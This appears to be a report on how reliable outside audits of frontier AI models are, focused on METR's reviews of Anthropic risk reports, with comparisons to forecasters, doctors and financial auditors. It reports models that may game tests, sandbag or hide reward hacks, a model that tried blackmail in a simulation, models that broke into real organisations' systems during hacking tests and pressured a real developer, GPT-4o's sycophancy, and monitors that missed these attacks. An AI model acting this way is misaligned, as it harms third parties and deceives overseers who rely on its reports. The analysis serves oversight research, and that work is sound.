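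A few weeks without reported problems are good evidence against frequent, obvious misbehaviour and against abilities that users would quickly notice, but poor evidence against rare faults. About 89% of faults that take a year on average to surface would still be undiscovered after six weeks.

METR doubts that reviews should centre on release. In January 2025 it argued that models can be dangerous before the public can use them, and it has since favoured periodic assessments of a whole company over reviews tied to one model (METR, 2026). Periodic assessments would suit systems like Model 2, but some would come too late to inform a particular release decision.

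### What METR could check for itself

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of the evidence it used. METR had already measured how long a software task each Claude model could complete, so it could independently judge the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex work. It also compared the public report with the unredacted one and confirmed that the public version marked the redactions accurately.

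For much of the rest, METR relied on what Anthropic told it. It sent the company a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would rest on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR approach other staff privately, but METR had completed only one such interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, although it considered them material to its assessment.

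In one checklist answer, Anthropic first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and still act on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction depended on Anthropic looking again and reporting what it found. An outside auditor who cannot inspect the training cannot tell how many other answers would change after a second look.

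The exchange also improved the report more broadly. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, and some of these are new, so Anthropic dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

The two reviews of the August 2026 report were based on very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also supplied extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Both reviews carry METR's name, so a reader could easily assume that the two sections received similar scrutiny.

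### Evidence that METR discounted

METR's objections often depend on whether a finding would look different if the model were dangerous. If it would look the same, then under the odds rule it is no reason to change an estimate.

Anthropic's 2025 report cited the hidden-objective experiments with human and AI auditors. METR was not surprised that the auditors succeeded, because the planted behaviours were common, easy to trigger and strange enough to notice, and some auditors could search the training data. It therefore gave the experiments little weight as evidence that Anthropic would catch a rare or sophisticated fault. Anthropic also cited the fact that people could easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign of limited ability. METR replied that a capable model can also be easy to trick.

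A subtler dispute concerned reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic had trained against the hacks it caught, which may also have taught the model to hide others. Anthropic replied that mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as hacks in its code, and argued that mentions would have fallen faster if the model were learning to hide its hacks. METR was not convinced that anyone knew how concealment would affect the two rates. Without knowing that, reviewers could not tell from the matching decline whether the model was hiding hacks.

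In May 2026 METR also discounted human testimony. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not automate research relied on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response, about 6% of the sample, as a "no".

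In March 2026, METR objected mainly to the alignment assessment, the set of tests Anthropic uses to look for harmful tendencies. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests and behaved better in them. It also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it thought similar behaviour might remain undetected. These misses provided a little feedback on the assessment, of a kind that auditors seldom get.

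### Why METR agreed anyway

In all five reviews METR accepted that the risk was low or very low, though in several it rejected much of the argument for that conclusion. The catastrophes these reports consider require a model that is able to cause them, is inclined to, and gets past the safeguards. An auditor who is confident that the model lacks the ability can therefore accept the conclusion without believing the developer's claims about the model's inclinations or the safeguards.

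To use invented figures, if there is a 1% chance that a model is capable enough to cause harm, a 20% chance that a capable model is inclined to, and a 50% chance that such a model would defeat the safeguards, the overall risk is 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%, so a sound verdict on the first model would not show that the second is safe.

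In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

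It is reasonable for an outside auditor such as METR to rely on limited capability, because it can measure capability with its own tests but has to take much of the alignment evidence from the developer. However, capability results depend partly on alignment, because a model might deliberately underperform in a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would gain little by sandbagging, since staff give weaker models fewer opportunities. METR disagreed, and suggested that a misaligned model might hide its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

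Anthropic has revised its reports in response to METR more often than it has publicly disputed METR's criticism. In both March and May 2026, METR published one review of the report it first received and another of the version it expected Anthropic to publish. Anthropic's own estimate of misalignment risk also rose from "very low" in early 2026 to "low" in August. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic concedes that its monitoring does not cover every use and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, so the admission may not be a reply to METR.

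A less charitable explanation of the pattern is that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation. An auditor who criticises the argument but accepts the conclusion gives the developer little reason to withdraw access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's ability to act as a check for this reason. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR was also willing to conclude in November that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold the company had set for itself.

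If the risk really was low each time, an excellent auditor would have agreed all five times, but so would one who never disagrees. Five identical verdicts therefore give no evidence that a reviewer can tell riskier systems from safer ones, and neither do the ratings of the hypothetical auditor who put every system at 20%.

### Why a model's own words are weak evidence

Much of the disputed evidence is text a model wrote, either in answer to questions about itself or as reasoning while it worked. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and Transluce's Steinhardt warned that it may not write that it has recognised the test. METR suggested in 2025 that this could be because recognising a test is easy enough to need no written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

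Training can also make a once-useful test unreliable. In one well-known simulation, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Several later models never did so, but Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the results, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says more generally that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

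Experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared what a model said with what it did. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking exercise with live internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts and pressed the project's developer to approve it (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). The developer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

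AISI published its investigation on 23 October. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. The model often answered that the attack would be harmful when asked, but it attacked when left to continue. The researchers then rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and the attack rate did not fall.

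An auditor who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would therefore have been reassured. The question tested whether the model could recognise harm, which it often could, but the answer was a poor guide to its conduct. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These replays started partway through a failing attempt, so the 83% does not show how often the model would attack in a fresh test.

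The written reasoning was misleading in a different way. Mythos 5 often justified continuing by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated, and AISI found no cases of the opposite error. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, because random mistakes would probably have gone both ways. But hacking exercises normally use simulated targets, so a model could learn from training to assume its targets are simulated, without any motive. AISI's earlier technical paper, quoted by Willison, left uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. Either way, an auditor who reads such reasoning may mistake a harmful action for a harmless one, a danger AISI also raises, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*.

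Questioning a model after the event has similar limits. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's machine during a test in January 2026. A later search of transcripts uncovered the incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). When Anthropic questioned the model, it answered 79% of the time that the machine had been built for the exercise and 21% of the time that it was a real machine but part of the exercise. It never answered that the victim was probably an unrelated organisation, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The answers matched the model's earlier reasoning, where it had considered that possibility in only 1% of passages. They help explain the attack, but an auditor who relied on them to identify the machine's owner would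 have been wrong every time.

### The case for reading them anyway

Investigators could describe Mythos 5's faulty justifications only because they had its written reasoning. In one passage, the model judged that the software site it was using was probably real, but it still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Its actions alone would not have revealed this false belief about the target, which a developer would correct differently from indifference to harm.

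Models also depend more on written reasoning as tasks become more complex. Anthropic argued in 2025 that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but objected that a model may not need to write down a simple thought such as "this is a test". Auditors can therefore give more weight to the reasoning behind a complex plan than to the absence of a single suspicious remark.

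When an auditor interviews a model, an admission of deception deserves more weight than a denial. Suppose the auditor puts the chance that the model is deceptive at 5%, a deceptive model admits it in 10% of interviews, and a model that isn't deceptive appears to admit it in 1%. An admission raises the probability of deception to about 34%, while a denial lowers it only to 4.6%. Interviews take little effort, so they can be worth running even if most of the answers are uninformative.

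Anthropic has used a related argument about sandbagging, which is that a model hiding its abilities might not mention this in its reasoning every time, but would probably do so at least once across many tests. For Opus 4.6, the company had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for signs of sandbagging. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that the argument will hold for more capable models, and notes that Opus 4.6 was already much better than its predecessors at keeping a secret task out of its reasoning. The argument also assumes that a model's lapses are independent, so if training has taught the model never to mention something, a thousand clean transcripts provide little more evidence than one.

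Developers can help by not grading a model's written reasoning during training, but Anthropic has not fully managed this. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report discloses that training exposed written reasoning to grading pressure. The same report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. An auditor can use any error Claude points out, because a person can check it. Claude's approval would be much weaker evidence, because the assessment is about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

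### What the published versions leave out

A review usually presents one agreed position, even when its authors disagree. Scripps News reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements over its November findings on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. If half a team puts a risk at 1% and the other half at 15%, a review that describes the risk only as "low" leaves out a disagreement that a manager deciding on a release would want to know about.

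Publication terms also affect what readers see. Anthropic could veto the October 2026 review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during its publication review. However, authors who know a company will read their draft may soften it in advance, and nobody would record that as a redaction. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of four developers, that it dropped some unflattering claims and set a high bar for contesting redactions.

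Redactions were a larger problem in November. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions and said the data could have helped competitors. METR could say which findings depended on redacted material, but readers still had to trust its interpretation, much as METR had to trust Anthropic's checklist answers a year earlier.

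Readers cannot tell from the documents whether "low" was right. METR gave no percentage for it in its summaries, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from them. Even with percentages, five reviews would be too few to judge by, since 20 cleared systems were too few in the earlier example.

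## Cases in which a review was later contradicted, and how long that took

Nobody can yet say whether METR's verdicts of "low" were right. A few other safety judgements have since proved wrong, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough detail to reconstruct what people believed, what evidence they relied on, and what changed their minds.

### Hacking tests that were online by mistake

Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built some of them. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and that neither company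 knew.

Four models used the connection to break into the systems of real organisations. (AISI's July exercise was a separate case, in which the testers had allowed internet access on purpose.)

- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target in January 2026. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it went on to break into an outside organisation's machine.
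- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

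The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, and nobody noticed the intrusions at the time. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, automatically and after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions either.

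On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own transcripts on 23 July, and the next day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress put the delay in finding them at about three months. The blogger thezvi asks whether a company that found these incidents only because of events at OpenAI would notice if its models went badly wrong.

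In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's machine during a test without the usual safeguards. This was still undiscovered in March, when METR took some comfort from the model's weeks in public use without major incidents. Because the test lacked those safeguards, the break-in is little evidence about public use, but it shows that an absence of known incidents can be partly because nobody has looked.

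### The transcripts that the search left out

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to read the transcripts because there were so many and because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic reported in September that staff had come across these in August while gathering material for METR, scanned them, and found a fourth incident.

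The July search missed the fourth incident because it never opened the transcript. Staff found the incident when they scanned the missing set of transcripts. A much wider search later found no other serious incidents, so there is no sign that the July search misread one in a transcript it did open.

The two failures need different remedies. A second reader who checked the July results would not have found the fourth incident, because it was not among the transcripts searched. Comparing those transcripts with a list of every run in Irregular's exercises might have shown that some were missing. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the fourth incident happened in an exercise built by the same partner, and that the model got out by a route already known from one of the first three.

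Staff accepted that the tool had covered everything relevant, and its results gave them no reason to doubt this, since a transcript that nobody opens cannot appear in a list of findings. An exact figure such as 141,006 may also make a search look more complete than it is. The resulting delay was fairly short. The January incident had gone unnoticed for six months before anyone searched, and the tool's omission added less than six weeks. Without the tool, staff could hardly have found the other three incidents in a day.

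Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude to read. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the search is thorough, because a search that missed a quarter of such incidents would still find all four about a third of the time. The four are also very similar, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incident.

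### Readers who believed the model

Misreading is also a danger, although it did not cause the July omission. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors, built on Opus 4.8, over the first three incidents to test whether it would have caught them. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed that incident, because it treated the model's written claim that everything was simulated as true. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

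Hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not always help. The monitor caught the research model's attack only because the model's reasoning identified and described the harm. When shown the actions alone, the monitor flagged nothing. A tool that read every transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have flagged all three incidents, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

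In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. A month later it also identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a task. AISI also reported motivated reasoning in its own case. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

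New experiments undermined the July account. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1%. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the PyPI attack. When they added evidence that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. Only an outright statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

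In July Anthropic took the research model's decision to stop, seen in a single transcript, as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better in such situations, but said this needed more testing. Here too, further tests did not clearly support the conclusion. When researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped again only about 5% of the time. In a simulated version of the exercise, two newer models did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs, far less often than Mythos 5 (82%) but more often than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (21% and 22%).

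Anthropic has also recorded some under-reliance. Its automated monitors flag faulty training environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns, and a person decides whether each flag is right. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training for longer. Anthropic suspects that such environments contributed to the incidents. It does not say how many flags were wrongly dismissed, so it is unclear whether under-reliance is more common than over-reliance.

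### An update withdrawn within days

In April 2025, OpenAI discovered within days that it had made a mistake in releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version proved sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

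Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests. A small group of users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test required for launch measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length. A few of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, mostly because its tone and style had changed, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The update had good results, and OpenAI launched it despite these concerns, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

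The A/B test deserved less weight than it got. OpenAI had recently started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the test measured success partly by the same kind of rating. A flattering model would probably get good ratings in the test too, so the favourable result was little or no evidence against sycophancy.

It is harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved, because one correct hunch does not show how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers report unease about 60% of faulty updates and 30% of sound ones. Their unease would then raise the probability of a fault from 10% to about 18%, which would justify a few days of extra tests but perhaps not cancelling the launch.

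Feedback came quickly because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations and people could recognise it. ChatGPT also had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The testers learned within days that their unease was justified. The cause was fairly easy to trace because the behaviour arrived with one update, which OpenAI could compare with the previous version. Auditors who look for rare or concealed faults have none of these advantages.

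OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase for some updates, in which volunteers would use the model and comment on it before launch. Some feedback would then arrive early enough to affect the launch decision.

A choice that Anthropic made about Mythos 5 is evidence against trusting testers over metrics, which the previous case might support. Anthropic trained one version of the model on early forms of exercises that reward a model for giving up when a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and another version without them. The version trained without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released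 that version, and is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake.

At OpenAI, there were hints of the fault in the testers' impressions but not in the metrics. At Anthropic, there was a hint of a problem in one metric, but staff, who were judging usability rather than safety, preferred the version that had it. Both companies had weak evidence of a problem and strong evidence that people would like the product.

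### Biological-weapons filters that were switched off

For nearly a year, Anthropic did not know that its biological-weapons filters were not running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. These filters are AI classifiers that block exchanges that could help someone make such a weapon. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the filters, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor.

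Anthropic published the first risk report under its current safety policy in February 2026, while the gap was open. It rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. It found the gap some time later and changed the rating to "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The Next Web adds that Anthropic corrected its assessment of the risk in February.

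The gap lasted partly because the filters failed without raising alerts. Traffic from the platforms carried a marker meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have caught. Staff who looked through the alerts would have found none from these platforms, which is also what they would have found if nobody there had asked for anything dangerous. Nobody could have told the two cases apart without checking that the filters were running.

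Anthropic then had to find out whether anyone had misused the models. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people had sent during the gap and flag transcripts for review. Of the 1,197 flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

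Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That conclusion relies heavily on Sonnet 5, since staff read only 92 transcripts. Reading unflagged exchanges at random would not help much, because dangerous ones are so rare. If 100 of the 133 million exchanges were dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 1% chance of containing one. Staff could learn more by planting a few hundred dangerous conversations in the data and counting how many the tool flagged.

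The discovery therefore contradicted the reasoning behind the February rating, but did not settle whether the rating itself was wrong. Nobody has shown that the gap led to any harm. Anthropic also concluded that other problems of the same kind, still unknown to it, are now more likely. thezvi agrees that this is the right concern, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

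It is unclear what led Anthropic to the gap. In April 2026 an outsider reported a different problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Neither The Next Web nor Clubic connects the two discoveries. Anthropic contained the second problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks by then.

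### Dates, delays and triggers

| Judgement | When people made it | When the contrary fact appeared | Delay | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hacking tests had no internet access (Opus 4.6) | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR |
| The same, for three later models | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About three months for the earliest | OpenAI disclosed a similar failure |
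| The July search covered all the runs with internet access | 30 July 2026 | August 2026 | About a month at most | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR |
| The first three incidents were mainly operational failures | 30 July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | One month | Anthropic investigated further |
| The GPT-4o update was fit to launch | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Three days | Users reacted, and staff monitored early use |
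| Chemical and biological risk was very low | February 2026 | After the February report; public on 14 August 2026 | Up to six months (the gap itself lasted 11) | Unclear |

Several of these errors were gaps in coverage. The July search left out a batch of transcripts, the February rating left out a group of platforms, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. An auditor could have judged all the evidence they had correctly and still missed all three. These cases don't show that gaps in coverage are the most common kind of error, because gaps may just be easier to discover afterwards. Somebody eventually comes across the missing material, whereas nobody has a reason to reopen a transcript that was misread as clean.

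The cases show that such errors happen and that some last for months, but not how often reviews are wrong. Calculating an error rate requires a count of all the judgements, including the correct ones, which don't lead to published corrections. If the two companies made 60 comparable judgements in this period, the six errors in the table would be 10% of them, and if they made 600, 1%. The count of six also depends partly on what counts as one error. The first two rows could count as a single error, because nobody had checked the connection in either case, or as seven, one for each run that attacked a real system.

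The count also leaves out errors that nobody has discovered, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose errors occurred at a steady rate over the past year and take two years on average to surface, with the same chance of discovery each month. Only about 21% would have surfaced by now, after an average of less than four months. Someone who looked only at the known cases would think errors surface about six times as fast as they do.

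Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked animals in a second catch. The same method can sometimes estimate how much two searches of the same material have both missed, but it assumes that the searches are independent. Anthropic's were not. Its first search found three incidents, and its widest search found those three and one more. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents, with none left to find. However, Anthropic already knew about all four when it ran the second search, and it used AI to read the transcripts both times, so both searches could have missed an incident that its models tend to treat as acceptable.

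The table also depends on who chooses to look for errors and publish them. Five of its six rows come from Anthropic, which searched its own records and disclosed what it found. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A developer that never searched its old transcripts would not appear in the table, however many errors it had made.

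## Evidence from other professions that judge with little feedback

AI auditing is too new for anyone to calculate how often its verdicts are wrong. Older professions have longer records, and they differ in how soon and how reliably their members learn whether they were right. They differ in other ways too, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of feedback. But the comparisons involve people who make such judgements for a living, unlike most of the experiments on AI advice.

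### Weather forecasters and doctors

Weather forecasters soon learn whether it rained, whatever probability they gave, so few if any professions have a kinder learning environment. In the United States, the National Weather Service has routinely issued rain probabilities to the public since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities.

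Doctors did much worse with pneumonia. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981, reprinted 2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, asked doctors at an outpatient clinic for the probability that each patient had the disease. When the doctors put the probability at nearly 90%, fewer than 20% of the patients had pneumonia. Yet they were sensitive to how much each symptom should raise or lower the probability. They were poorly calibrated but could discriminate to some extent, a little like the hypothetical Auditor B, whose ratings needed only a conversion table.

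Feedback does not explain the doctors' error very well, although it is an obvious explanation for the difference. Christensen-Szalanski found in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that doctors ordered X-rays more often for patients they thought more likely to have pneumonia. They would therefore see many of their false alarms and few of their misses. That should have taught them that their high estimates were too high, but they still made this mistake.

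Several other things could explain it:

- Missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a doctor may say "90%" and mean "treat this as pneumonia". Christensen-Szalanski found that most doctors seemed to act once the probability passed a threshold, but that the threshold varied widely between doctors.
- Forecasters state probabilities every day as part of the job. Most doctors rarely have to put a number on a diagnosis.
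- Rain is common in many places, while pneumonia is uncommon among people with a cough, and it is easy to overestimate something rare.
- Forecasters may have guidance forecasts to start from. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, devoted one of three experiments to how such guidance affects rain probabilities.

The quality of the cues matters as well. Among 56 paediatricians at different stages of training, those with more training were better calibrated and discriminated better when predicting which chest X-rays would show pneumonia, but they were not consistently better at predicting the results of throat cultures. Both tests show doctors whether they were right, so the more likely explanation is that the cues from a sore throat are less informative.

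Pre-deployment review resembles medical diagnosis more than weather forecasting. Serious faults are rare, a false alarm seems less harmful than a miss, and auditors choose which cases to examine more closely based on their own suspicions. But doctors still have big advantages over auditors. Pneumonia does not change from year to year, doctors see many similar patients, and an X-ray usually settles the question within a day. An AI auditor as badly calibrated as these doctors would have far fewer chances to discover it.

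### Financial auditors who disagree with a client

Financial auditors are closer to AI auditors in that the company they check pays them, a failure may take years to appear, and many of the figures they check have no correct answer. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found that financial auditors proposed smaller corrections when evidence contradicting the client came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist, particularly if the client had used relatively objective inputs.

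*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working-paper version of the study, describes an exercise with 170 audit seniors at the four largest accounting firms. Seniors run much of the work on a client. The participants had about four years' experience on average, and only 4% had worked with AI on an audit. In the exercise, they audited a bank that had set aside money for loans its customers might not repay. Their own firm's evidence suggested that the bank had set aside too little and so overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank was confident in its method and preferred to change nothing.

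Half the participants read that this evidence came from the firm's valuation specialists, and the other half read that it came from the firm's AI system. The evidence was identical, and the firm vouched for both in the same words. The experiment also varied how the bank had valued the property behind its loans. In one version, its loan officers used their judgement and a mixture of methods, while in the other, staff applied monthly market data uniformly. The participants then proposed a correction.

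| Source of the contrary evidence | Bank relied on its staff's judgement | Bank relied on market data |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.1 million | $19.8 million |
| AI system | $19.9 million | $11.2 million |

Participants who heard from human specialists moved 71–79% of the way to the $28 million. Those who heard from the AI moved 71% of the way when the bank's method was loose, but only 40% when it looked rigorous. That method was less rigorous than it looked, because in both versions the bank had used the two most favourable of three property price indices and left out the third.

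Participants rated the quality of the bank's evidence much the same whether a person or the AI contradicted it, but the evidence swayed their decision more when the AI did. *Evidence specificity and auditors' heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) suggests that auditors use whether the source is human as a shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence.

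The result is less secure than it looks in the table. The researchers excluded 29 people who failed questions about what they had read, including 12 of the 47 in the group that proposed $11.2 million but only 3 of the 50 in the group that proposed $22.1 million. With all 199 people included, the evidence that the bank's method mattered more when the AI disagreed was not statistically significant (p = 0.16, compared with 0.02 after the exclusions). Each participant also made only one decision and never learned how the loans turned out, so the study cannot show whether experience would change their behaviour.

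An AI auditor may face the same choice when a tool flags something worrying and the developer replies with a tidy set of benchmark scores. If the result carries over, the auditor will give the flag too little weight when the developer's case looks most rigorous. AI auditors may also be easier to sway than the financial auditors were, because they have no accounting standards to apply and no sum of money to dispute.

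### Later studies of the same reluctance

Later research extends this result with a different experiment. In *What’s Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) had highly experienced financial auditors judge an aggressive discount rate that a client had chosen. The choice of rate can change an asset's value considerably. A human specialist always said the rate was aggressive, but had relied on AI either heavily or lightly. Just before this task, the auditors had written about either their weakest professional skill, often a digital one, or their strongest.

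In *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, Moone (2026) reports that auditors who had written about a weakness discounted a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist less competent, while auditors who had written about a strength did neither. A second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their journey to work. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did.

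Peecher and colleagues conclude that apparent distrust of algorithms can be a defence of one's own expertise. Moone reports strong and consistent effects, and the participants were practitioners at Dutch audit firms who worked on paper under supervision. However, the effect of a few minutes of writing just before a task is weak evidence of how auditors feel over months of work. The explanation may also apply less to AI auditors, who presumably count AI among their stronger skills.

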